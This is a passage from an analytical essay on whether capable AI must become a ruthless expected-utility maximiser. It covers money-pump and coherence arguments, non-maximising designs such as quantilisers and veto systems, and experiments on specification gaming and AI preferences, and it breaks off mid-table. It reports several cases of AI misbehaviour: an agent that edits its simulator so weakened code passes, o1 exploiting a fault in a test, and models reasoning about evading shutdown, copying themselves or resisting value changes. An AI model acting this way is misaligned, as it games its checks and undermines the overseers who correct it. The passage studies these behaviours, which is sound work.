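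This seems plausible for a machine that already has preferences, but the pressure doesn't determine which preferences it ends up with. The victim of the money pump could stop its losses by reversing any one of its three preferences. Reversing its preference for C over A would give the ranking A, B, C, and reversing one of the others would give B, C, A or C, A, B. All three rankings protect it equally well from the trader. If option A is to leave a town alone, the machine could end up ranking that first, second or last. It isn't even obvious that the machine has a reason to change, since by its own standards each swap was worth paying for.

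The argument was still going on in 2026. A commenter who thought Shah had missed the point gave an example like the money pump, with apples, bananas and cherries, and then argued that AI training discourages such circular behaviour. Reinforcement learning usually grades a system on later outcomes, so a strategy that goes in circles gets a worse grade. Training would also eliminate a strange preference for histories full of circular trades, the commenter argued. The commenter cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence, saying that agents with preferences about arbitrary small choices would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

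Another commenter answered that the case for danger rests on two claims. The first is that the machine cares about outcomes, and the second is that a very competent machine of that kind would be dangerous. Shah's point was that the first claim needs its own argument. The way AI is trained might provide one, and this commenter strongly expected powerful AI to care almost entirely about outcomes. Shah, too, later wrote that deep reinforcement learning would probably lead to strongly goal-directed systems, though not beyond reasonable doubt.

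So the two sides may largely agree about what will happen, but the reply from training changes the explanation. If systems become maximisers because people grade them on outcomes, the training method is the cause. A system trained to imitate people would get a better grade for copying their inconsistencies, including any circular trades they made.

### An egg, an album and a dollar

Thornley rejects the first of the two premises, that violating an axiom always exposes an agent to a sure loss. He concentrates on completeness, the axiom that an agent with no preference between two options must like them equally. Someone who likes two pots of ten one-dollar bills equally will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh bill. But someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. If they had liked the egg and the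 album equally, the dollar would have made them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

A person with this gap can't be an expected utility maximiser. The album would need to have the same utility as the egg alone and the same utility as the egg with the dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, but the person prefers to have the dollar.

There is a money pump for people with gaps. Call the egg with a dollar A, the album B, and the egg alone A−. The owner of A knows that a trader will offer B for A, and will then offer A− for B. The owner can do one of three things:

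- refuse the first swap and keep A;
- accept the first swap, refuse the second, and keep B;
- accept both swaps and end up with A−.

The owner has no preference between A and B or between B and A−, so might accept both swaps and lose a dollar for nothing, but doesn't have to. Thornley suggests never choosing an option that is worse than one you previously turned down. Under this rule, an owner who has swapped A for the album must refuse A−. Refusing doesn't go against the owner's preferences, because the owner didn't prefer A− to the album.

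Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent from every money pump of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences. Suppose an agent can give up X for a later choice between Y and Z. If it foresees that choice, it will give up X only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule forbids Y and leaves Z. The agent can't prefer Y to Z, because Z would then also be worse than X and the agent would have kept X. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

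This is why Thornley denies that there are any "coherence theorems", if that means theorems showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk avoidable losses. Dutch book arguments, which describe bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments in 2022, but his arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so those axioms also lose their support if completeness fails.

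Some readers objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is obviously a coherence theorem, since it shows that an agent with four intuitive properties can be described as a maximiser. This dispute is mostly about what the term "coherence theorem" means. Thornley accepts the theorem but denies that it shows what an agent must do to avoid losses.

A more serious objection comes up in the discussion of *Why not subagents*, a post about agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent has A, could trade it for B, and could then trade B for A+, which it prefers to A. It has no preference between B and either of the others. If it doesn't foresee the second trade, it may keep A and miss A+. Real agents are sometimes short-sighted, so perhaps they have a reason to complete their preferences. But doing so helps only if the new preferences lead the agent to take B. A short-sighted agent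 with complete preferences that ranked B below A would also keep A and miss A+.

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works if we only want to model an AI's behaviour, whereas Thornley asks whether the AI would actually decide by maximising. The owner who refused to swap the album for the egg might have accepted if they had owned the album all along, so the refusal doesn't show that they prefer the album. To predict what they will do, an observer needs to know what they have already turned down. A utility function over whole histories could include that information, but Shah showed that any behaviour fits some function of that kind.

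Preference gaps matter here because human-like agents seem to have many of them. A parent choosing between time with a child and a career may prefer neither, and a small pay rise may not change that. If Thornley is right, a machine could have such gaps without being irrational.

### Refusing any risk

Bales thinks the simplest problem with the first premise is continuity, because nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents that violate it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, where C is someone's death, and will not accept any risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. This agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, a 0.1% risk, or even a one-in-a-trillion risk. It gets a lower risk of C for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss, though the bargain may seem poor. One could argue that advanced AI would avoid poor bargains as well as guaranteed losses, but Bales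 is sceptical of that.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) describes an agent that has absolute duties but can ignore tiny risks of violating them. Without that allowance, an agent with a duty not to kill could hardly drive to the supermarket, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. Barrington's agent first compares how badly each option is expected to violate its duties, rounding that figure so that small risks count as zero. It uses the expected value of the consequences only to break ties.

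This agent violates independence. Barrington shows this with a story about Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will do nothing.

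If Ronnie knew that the chamber was loaded, he would have a duty not to shoot. If he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. So he shouldn't pull the trigger in either case, but he doesn't know which case he is in. If the 1% risk of killing her rounds down to zero, that duty no longer settles what he should do, and the chance of saving many lives makes pulling the trigger the better choice. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent all these choices.

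Barrington argues that agents with absolute duties would not be irrational or face pressure from their environment to become maximisers. A defender of the axioms could point out that Ronnie has a reason to pay not to find out which chamber is in position, because once he knows, he won't shoot. Bales also accepts that money pumps for independence exist. Still, if this is a defect, it comes from taking a duty not to kill more seriously than any maximiser can. An agent can therefore violate the axioms because it is too concerned about people, as well as because it is confused.

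### Whether coherence is worth its cost

The second premise is that capable AI will avoid exploitation. This doesn't follow from the fact that exploitation drains an agent's resources, because avoiding it may use up resources too. Suppose the victim of the money pump meets one dishonest trader a year and loses 30 units to him, while finding and fixing every inconsistency in its preferences would use up 50 units a year. The victim is better off accepting the loss. When Shah set out the argument, he noted that an agent might leave an incoherence unfixed because fixing it wasn't worth the effort.

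An agent with 1,000 options has 166,167,000 sets of three in which its preferences could form a cycle. It can avoid checking them by giving every option a number and ranking the options by it, because such a ranking can't contain a cycle. This is easy in principle for a paperclip maker, which only has to estimate how many paperclips each option would produce. It is harder for an agent with many ends that affect one another. Just 50 things that might or might not happen give $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, combinations to value. The difficulty of being coherent could therefore favour simple objectives for practical reasons. Shah made the related point that a utility function written explicitly into a machine would have to be fairly simple, and that simple ones seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. A machine might avoid this limit by learning a compact way to score outcomes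 that still reflected many human concerns.

Besides assigning numbers to outcomes, a maximiser has to find the best action. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that computing the best choice is intractable for many of the decisions people face. People therefore rely on rules of thumb and settle for options that are good enough. Machines need shortcuts too, as Heylighen's chess example showed.

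Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a rational agent. It isn't sufficient because the theory doesn't address which preferences are acceptable. As an alternative, they suggest tool-like systems that are only locally coherent, meaning that their preferences are consistent within a task but don't form a single utility function. For example, a system might rank both driving routes and translations consistently, but have no way to weigh driving time against translation quality. A trader could exploit that gap only if the system had to trade one for the other.

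Many systems do have to make trades like that. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million to save one life with one treatment but refuses to spend $10,000 to save a life with another. It could save 100 people instead of one by moving the million dollars to the second treatment. This is probably the best argument for coherence, because it doesn't depend on a dishonest trader. Any agent that spends one budget on several things will waste some of it if its trade-offs are inconsistent. The argument applies much more to machines that manage large budgets across many activities than to a route planner.

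### Coherent concern for people

The hospital example also shows that coherence can serve human welfare. Becoming more consistent helps an agent get more of whatever it values, which in the hospital's case is saving lives.

Consider two machines that can each make a million paperclips by destroying a city of 100,000 people. One counts only paperclips, so it destroys the city. The other subtracts a billion from its score for every person it kills:

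$$u = \text{paperclips} - 10^9 \times \text{deaths}$$

For this machine, destroying the city has a utility of about $-10^{14}$, so it leaves the city alone. Both machines' preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, and no money pump works on either. A machine that cared about friendship, music and one particular valley could be just as coherent, as long as it traded them off consistently.

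A coherent agent can also care about how it acts. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a post from May 2026, describes a trading program that works out what a pure profit maximiser would do. The program gets a utility of 1 for copying that action if it is legal, or for making no trade if it is illegal. It maximises a utility function and never breaks the law for profit, provided it judges correctly what is legal. According to the post, people who cite the theorem are often really worried that agents concerned only with the state of the world may be easier to train, or may outcompete the rest. Those worries are reasonable, but they concern training and competition rather than what rationality requires.

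The continuity axiom does require the second machine, which cares about people, to accept a small enough risk of killing someone if the gain is large enough. If it subtracts a billion paperclips for each death, it would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of killing one person in return for two paperclips. People also accept small risks to others when they drive. The machine's designers could make it more careful by subtracting a trillion paperclips for each death. The axioms allow any finite penalty, including the paperclip maker's zero, so coherence can't explain why a machine gives deaths no weight.

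## 2012 to 2026: designs that do not maximise, and whether they would last

A machine can give something no weight because its designers left it out of the objective. What people want is hard to measure, so designers usually settle for a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when maximising a proxy does serious damage. Some researchers see that damage as a reason not to build maximisers and have proposed several other ways for a machine to choose what to do.

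### What a proxy leaves out

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people value several features of the world and always prefer more of each. The features compete for limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. The machine's objective omits at least one of these features and rises with each of the others. If the machine keeps increasing its objective until the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value.

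The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum in the final state, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature it is scored on, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. It has four features, but two are enough to show the effect. Let $a$ be advertising revenue and $w$ the well-being of the community. People value the total, $a + w$, but the system's objective is $a$ alone. Users' limited attention means $a^2 + w^2$ can't exceed 100.

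| Revenue | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the total rises a little, so a designer who checked only the early results would think the system was working. After that, the loss of well-being outweighs each gain in revenue.

The theorem doesn't imply that people always end up worse off. If they cared about revenue a thousand times as much as well-being, the last row would be close to the best they could get. To guarantee a severe loss, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions. Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very far.

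Suppose revenue $a$ and well-being $w$ always add up to 10 units, well-being can go below zero, and people's utility is $-2^{-a} - 2^{-w}$, so each extra unit of either matters less than the one before. With 5 units of each, utility is about −0.06. If the machine pushes revenue to 15, well-being falls to −5 and utility to about −32. At 20 and −10, utility is about −1,024. How low utility gets depends on how far well-being can fall.

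The 2020 meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, mentions a concern about how well the results apply to current systems. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the paper thought expected utility maximisation was not a great model of the AI systems people will build by default. Engineers at a real company would probably notice well-being falling and change the objective.

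Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse that remedy too. If people keep revising the objective to include whatever they currently care about most, the machine can make them steadily better off, provided it does not waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in. If it might waste resources, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to turn it off immediately. People must also remain able to revise the objective, and a capable maximiser would have reason to stop them, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued. So the remedy requires a machine that does not simply maximise its current objective.

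### How much an objective would have to contain

Designers can also train a machine on human judgements instead of writing its objective by hand. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the problem remains if the objective is fixed and scores only outcomes. They imagine an agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent making random edits would struggle to get a single change accepted.

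Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain:

$$\text{bits} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p} \times D(V \,\|\, \varepsilon)$$

Here $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that it could bring about any one outcome. $V$ is the lowest acceptable value of the result, and $\varepsilon$ is slightly more than people could expect if the agent maximised an objective unrelated to their preferences. $D$ measures how far apart $V$ and $\varepsilon$ are when both are treated as probabilities. If $p$ is one in a million, $V$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, then $D$ is about 4 and the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be easy to supply.

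Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger. They suggest that describing one acceptable outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers would need millions or billions of such descriptions because most of the outcomes would turn out to be unattainable. This assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. People generalise much better than that. Someone who knows that it is bad to black out a hospital doesn't need to be told separately that it is bad to black out a school. The theorem therefore identifies conditions under which a safe objective would require too much information to specify, but it doesn't show that real objectives meet those conditions.

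The same paper proves that restraint can help. However little information the objective can contain, some objective combined with some degree of restraint does better than having no informed agent at all, as long as some default behaviours are better than others. The restrained agent gains points for achieving its objective and loses points for straying from default behaviour. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or stop the training early. But Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that restraint also limits how much good the system can do.

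### Satisficers and quantilisers

A *satisficer* looks for a good enough option and takes it. Unlike the earlier machine that kept checking its 1,000 paperclips, a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips can stop once it finds a plan that meets the target.

But many plans can be good enough. Bending some wire would meet the target, and so would turning a town into a factory or taking a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of nine million paperclips. The rule doesn't determine which plan the machine chooses, so the result may depend on which one it finds first. In the earlier example with one end state on the left and three on the right, a satisficer that picked at random among the good-enough end states would still go right three times in four. It would share the maximiser's bias towards the side with more options.

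*Aspiration-based* agents have a tighter target. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes algorithms that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a given number. If that number is 1,000 paperclips, an agent that already expects exactly 1,000 has no reason to check them again, and a plan certain to yield a million would miss the target. But a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a million paperclips, and otherwise none, also has an expected value of 1,000, so the target alone doesn't rule out extreme plans.

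Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* deals with this by using information about which actions are normal. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, explains how it works. The designers start with a range of possible actions and weight each one, for example by how likely a person would be to take it. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility, then uses the original weights to pick at random from the top tenth, or some other fraction.

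Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary actions is disastrous. In the worst case, the disastrous actions all score in the top tenth and make up 1 in 100 of the actions there, so a quantiliser that picks at random from that tenth has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing one. If one of them scored highest, a maximiser would certainly take it. A quantiliser that picks from the top fraction $q$ can't raise the probability of any action by more than a factor of $1/q$, so its expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of acting normally. Taylor showed that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves more expected utility.

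The guarantee holds even if the designers do not know which actions are disastrous. For example, an AI built to cure cancer might find that it could lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal disease. The designers do not need to have thought of this, as long as people would almost never do it.

But the guarantee weakens as the machine is set to find better plans. Picking from the top tenth is roughly like asking ten people for a plan and using the best one. To find a plan that only one person in 1,000 would think of, the quantiliser has to pick from about the top thousandth, which raises the limit on its chance of disaster from 1% to 100%. Repetition also adds to the danger, since a machine that takes a 1% risk 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. MIRI's announcement also warns that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and that much depends on how the designers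 choose the original range of actions.

### Uncertainty, services and prohibitions

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are. It learns about them from what people do, including when they try to turn it off.

Suppose the machine thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the machine asks first, and people can tell whether the plan is good, they will allow it 60% of the time and stop it otherwise. Asking therefore has an expected value of 6, which gives the machine a reason to let people stop it.

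This machine is a maximiser, which shows that a maximiser doesn't have to be ruthless. However, it has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. If it is 99.9% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.98 and asking is worth 9.99, so it will go ahead if asking causes a delay that reduces the value by 0.05. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but a machine that was just as confident because it had learned something false about people would also stop asking.

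Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether people need a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task. To build a bridge, one system might propose designs, another might test them and a third might estimate costs, while people decide what to build. The design system could search extremely hard for the best bridge, but it would search only through designs, not through ways to get more steel. Like the chess programs discussed earlier, it would have an objective but would not plan actions in the wider world. The danger returns if someone connects the services into one system that chooses its own tasks.

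Barrington's agent puts its absolute duties before any benefit, but ignores small enough risks of violating them. Whether a risk is small enough depends on the expected violation, not just on the probability. The agent may ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person, but not the same risk of killing a billion people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. The agent can also have a duty not to interfere with its off switch, even if it would prefer to stay on.

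Barrington suggests two ways to train such an agent. One is to punish it for taking an unacceptable risk even when the result is good. For example, it would be punished for prescribing a painkiller that had a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovered. The other is to pair a maximiser with a second system that can veto its actions. Because the maximiser can affect the world only through the second system, it learns not to propose forbidden actions.

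It might also learn to propose acts that the vetoer wrongly allows. Barrington accepts that the duties need precise wording, because an agent forbidden to kill people might make them so miserable that they killed themselves. An agent could also split one forbidden risk into many tiny ones. Barrington proposes making the rounding stricter as the agent's past risks add up.

### Whether a limited machine would build an unlimited one

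In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, written when o1 was OpenAI's latest model, Yudkowsky doubts that designs like these would last. One of his reasons is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, or turn itself into one, because that could be a good enough way to reach its target, just as even a very lazy person might like to have servants who aren't lazy.

A satisficer can sometimes gain by changing how it chooses. Suppose one needs to average 90 paperclips a day. On half of days its supplier fails and it makes 80. On the rest it can have 90 immediately or 100 if it waits an hour. It takes the 90 because that is good enough, so it averages 85. If it could make itself wait, it would average 90 and meet its target.

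But to fix this, the satisficer only has to commit itself to waiting, not become a maximiser in everything it does. The satisficing rule allows it to build a maximiser but doesn't require it to, so whether it builds one depends on its other options. The risk is greatest when the target is hard to reach and building a maximiser is easy. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a good argument against relying on satisficing alone.

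The argument that a satisficer might build a maximiser works less well against the other designs. MIRI argues in its announcement that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilise. If people would launch an unrestricted maximiser in only one out of a million actions, a quantiliser that picks at random from the top tenth of those actions would launch one in at most one out of 100,000. That figure could be higher if the designers use the actions of engineers who build powerful optimisers for a living, because launching one may not be unusual for them.

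Barrington's agent would refuse to build a maximiser if its duties covered deaths caused by its creations and it foresaw a serious risk of such deaths. Russell's machine would build one only if it expected people to want it. A bridge-design service couldn't build a maximiser, but a service that writes AI software might.

### Whether bounded goals are harder to get

Yudkowsky also argues that a goal covering the machine's whole model of the world is simpler than one with an extra part limiting it in space, time and effort. He compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. A programmer could make it give away a pawn or two when it was sure of winning, but that version would not be simpler.

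This is true, but the extra part can be small. A rule that stops counting paperclips at 1,000 takes one line of code. Limiting effort and side effects is harder, as the example of the machine that kept checking its paperclips showed. Still, a designer who can write the goal directly can at least try to limit them. Simplicity matters more when the goal comes from training instead of a designer.

For that case, Yudkowsky imagines that training gives a machine a messy goal with a hundred parts. He argues that at least one part would probably be unbounded, so the machine could always do slightly better by using a little more energy. If each part independently had a 5% chance of being unbounded, the chance that at least one was would be over 99%. But the parts might not be independent. If training produced a goal that excluded anything far away or far in the future, that could limit all hundred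 parts at once, and the chance of any being unbounded might stay near 5%. The argument also assumes that training produces goals about the state of the world, which Shah said needed its own support.

Human appetites are some evidence against Yudkowsky, since natural selection gave people many wants that fade once satisfied. He replies that nobody has offered an easygoing person the universe, so we can't tell what that person would do with it. He also points out that humanity as a whole has been relentless, even though many individuals were content with very little. That seems right, but it means that a group can be relentless even if most of its members aren't, and the same could be true of the companies that build AI.

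### What buyers reward

Yudkowsky's simplest argument is commercial, and he thinks it holds without the technical ones. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that can cure cancer and do original engineering, and an AI that gives up easily can't do either. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would keep going.

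As evidence that this is already happening, he cites a security test in which o1 found its target offline because of a fault and got the answer by exploiting another fault in the test's setup. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers, which taught it to notice mistakes and try other approaches. The example supports his claim that training on hard problems produces persistence, but it doesn't show what customers choose, and he gives no sales figures or other market data.

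Customers probably do pay for persistence, but not obviously for a machine whose goal has no limit. A hospital wants a system that keeps working on a difficult diagnosis, but gains nothing if the system takes over the power station to make the diagnosis slightly more certain. A company whose AI deletes its customers' records will lose those customers. So the market rewards some kinds of restraint, at least where the buyer suffers the damage and can tell what caused it.

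The argument is stronger when the damage falls on other people, or is rare and enormous. A developer who makes a quantiliser pick from the top hundredth instead of the top tenth will have a better product almost every day. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary actions is disastrous, the upper limit on its chance of disaster rises from 1% to 10%, but customers may see nothing wrong for years. A vetoer that sometimes blocks harmless requests would annoy customers every week, so there would be pressure to weaken it too. Even if Barrington's agent would never drop its duties by itself, a company could train the next version differently.

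Competition makes this worse, because the most reckless developer may matter more than the average one. If each of ten developers has an independent 90% chance of keeping its systems limited, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. How much this matters depends on whether one unlimited machine could overpower everyone else, including people using the limited ones.

If Yudkowsky is right about the market, optimisation would still produce ruthless machines, but through companies' optimising rather than the machines' own reasoning. The industry would resemble Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system, counting profit and leaving out the safety of outsiders. As in their model, people could change the objective, for example by making developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Yudkowsky thinks the answer is an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere.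 Such a treaty would change what developers build but not what it is rational for a machine to do.

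## 2016 to 2026: what training has produced

Modern AI systems get whatever goals they have from training, and developers rarely write those goals by hand. Experiments over the past decade therefore give some evidence about which kinds of training lead to ruthless behaviour.

The earliest examples come from *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a higher score. In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but its scores averaged about 20% higher than human players'.

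*Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designers wanted. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) gives the example of a negotiating agent whose developers rewarded it for successful negotiations but did not penalise it for abandoning human language. The agent developed a language that people could not understand and used it to negotiate successfully with earlier versions of itself.

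Optimisation and design each explain part of the boat's behaviour. A weaker program might never have found the lagoon. But the boat circled there for points because people had chosen points as the reward. If they had rewarded getting round the course instead, the same search would have led the boat towards winning the race.

A trained system can also go wrong when the reward is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the far right, often running past the coin.

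Throughout training, the agent had earned the same reward for reaching the coin as for reaching the end of the level, so the scores did not distinguish the two goals. More optimisation on the same levels would not have helped, but the agent missed the coin much less often when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect much stranger gaps between reward and goal in powerful AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers do not get the goal they train for, just as natural selection did not produce people who want only to pass on their genes. People evolved to like energy-rich food, but later invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Someone who had seen only our early ancestors could hardly have predicted that.

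CoinRun supports part of this argument, since the agent's learned goal differed from the rewarded one. It gives less support to the claim that such goals will be bizarre, because anyone who looked at the training levels might have guessed that the agent would learn to run right. However, the researchers could fix the problem only because they knew what to vary. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers can't rehearse the moment when a machine first becomes able to overpower them. If they are right, a machine's indifference to people would be an accident of training rather than a result of the machine's reasoning.

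### Search or imitation

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect ruthless machines (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Byrnes grants that ruthlessness would be very strange in a random object or program. But his argument concerns machines that can do impressive things on their own, such as running innovative companies for years or inventing new scientific paradigms. A machine that picked its actions at random would almost certainly never do these things, so something must explain how a capable machine finds actions that work.

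Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. In the first, which he calls consequentialism, the machine has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. In the second, imitation, developers train the machine to predict what a skilled person would do, and it then does what it predicts.

Byrnes argues that search algorithms are ruthless by default because they look for whatever scores highest, by any available means. If the objective is to make a person happy, the system may forcibly drug them. An objective that penalizes lying may turn into one that penalizes getting caught. He says researchers who built such systems in the 2010s regularly saw this kind of behavior. Social instincts restrain most people, and programmers might give machines something similar, but he thinks nobody knows how yet.

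An AI that imitates people is not ruthless by default, because most of the people it copies are not ruthless. Byrnes thinks today's language models get almost all their abilities from imitating human text, so he expects them to behave mildly, but this doesn't reassure him about superintelligence. He argues that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence instead. If someone finds a way to take them far beyond human knowledge, he argues, they will have to make full use of search, which would make them ruthless too.

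On this argument, a machine is ruthless because of how people build it, and language models show that people can build other kinds of machine. But if Byrnes is right, nobody can get superintelligence from those other kinds. He does not prove that search and imitation are the only explanations for an AI's competence. The two can also combine, since human scientists plan for outcomes, copy their teachers and care about other people.

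A commenter on the post made a similar objection. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on language models, and a model that starts by imitating people might learn to pursue outcomes while keeping human-like goals. People invented writing without being ruthless, so a good enough imitation of people should be able to make similar inventions.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks present models could not build up new sciences there the way people have since 30,000 BC. Models that could would probably need to keep changing their own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. He concludes that they would have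 to select for what achieves results, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries until everything came from that selection.

Whether the process removes kindness depends largely on what it selects. Keeping the theories that predict experiments correctly need not remove it, since a kind chemist and an indifferent one can accept the same chemistry. Keeping whatever methods get the most results might remove it, because deceiving a rival or ignoring a safety rule sometimes gets results. Developers could periodically repeat the training for good character, but this training seems to rely on patterns in human writing, where people who promise to be honest usually go on to be honest. It may therefore work less well on a model that has drifted far from human writing.

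Humanity has already done the kind of open-ended discovery that Byrnes's box requires, and most people still have some sympathy for others. The two can therefore coexist, at least in creatures whose social instincts come from their genes. A language model's concern for others would come from the text it had learned to imitate, and nobody has yet tested whether that concern would last as long.

### What language models prefer

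Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, fitted a utility to each outcome, and checked how well these utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting.

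More capable models gave more coherent answers. Preferences among three outcomes can form eight patterns, two of which are cycles like the one in the money pump, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

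This resembles the coherence that Omohundro predicted, but it may come from imitating human writing. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suggest that overlapping training text is the reason. Human writing ranks health above illness very consistently, and a better imitator would reproduce that consistency without any pressure to avoid losses. The "A" or "B" format also hides the preferential gaps that Thornley described, because a model can't reply that it has no preference. The results fit good imitation at least as well as optimisation, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

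The models' preferences were coherent but not simple, since they covered hundreds of different outcomes. Some were preferences no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked outright, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

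The method behind these exchange rates can turn a modest difference in utility into a large ratio. For each kind of good, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of having $N$ units of it:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

Suppose $a$ is 1 for lives in two countries, and $b$ is 2.3 higher for the first country than for the second. One life in the first country then counts as much as ten in the second, because $\ln 10$ is about 2.3. If $b$ were 4.6 higher instead, one life in the first country would count as much as a hundred in the second.

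Larger models were less favourable to gaining power by coercion, but also to having their values changed later. The second preference resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom described, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it does not show that present models actively resist such changes. Most of the evidence concerns models' stated preferences rather than their actions. The researchers also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new scenarios. This suggests that at least some of these values come from training.

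### Whether more reinforcement learning brings more power-seeking

If reinforcement learning makes a model search harder for results, it might also make the model more inclined to protect itself and gather resources. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. They wrote tasks to see whether models would reason about actions such as evading shutdown, copying themselves or deceiving people, and had another model judge the replies. They reported more of this reasoning in models trained mainly through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers than in models trained on people's ratings. But the models also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

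*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by following a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model's developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The researchers gave it the same 76 tasks at 16 points during that training.

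| Point in training | Tasks with power-seeking or deceptive reasoning, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 |
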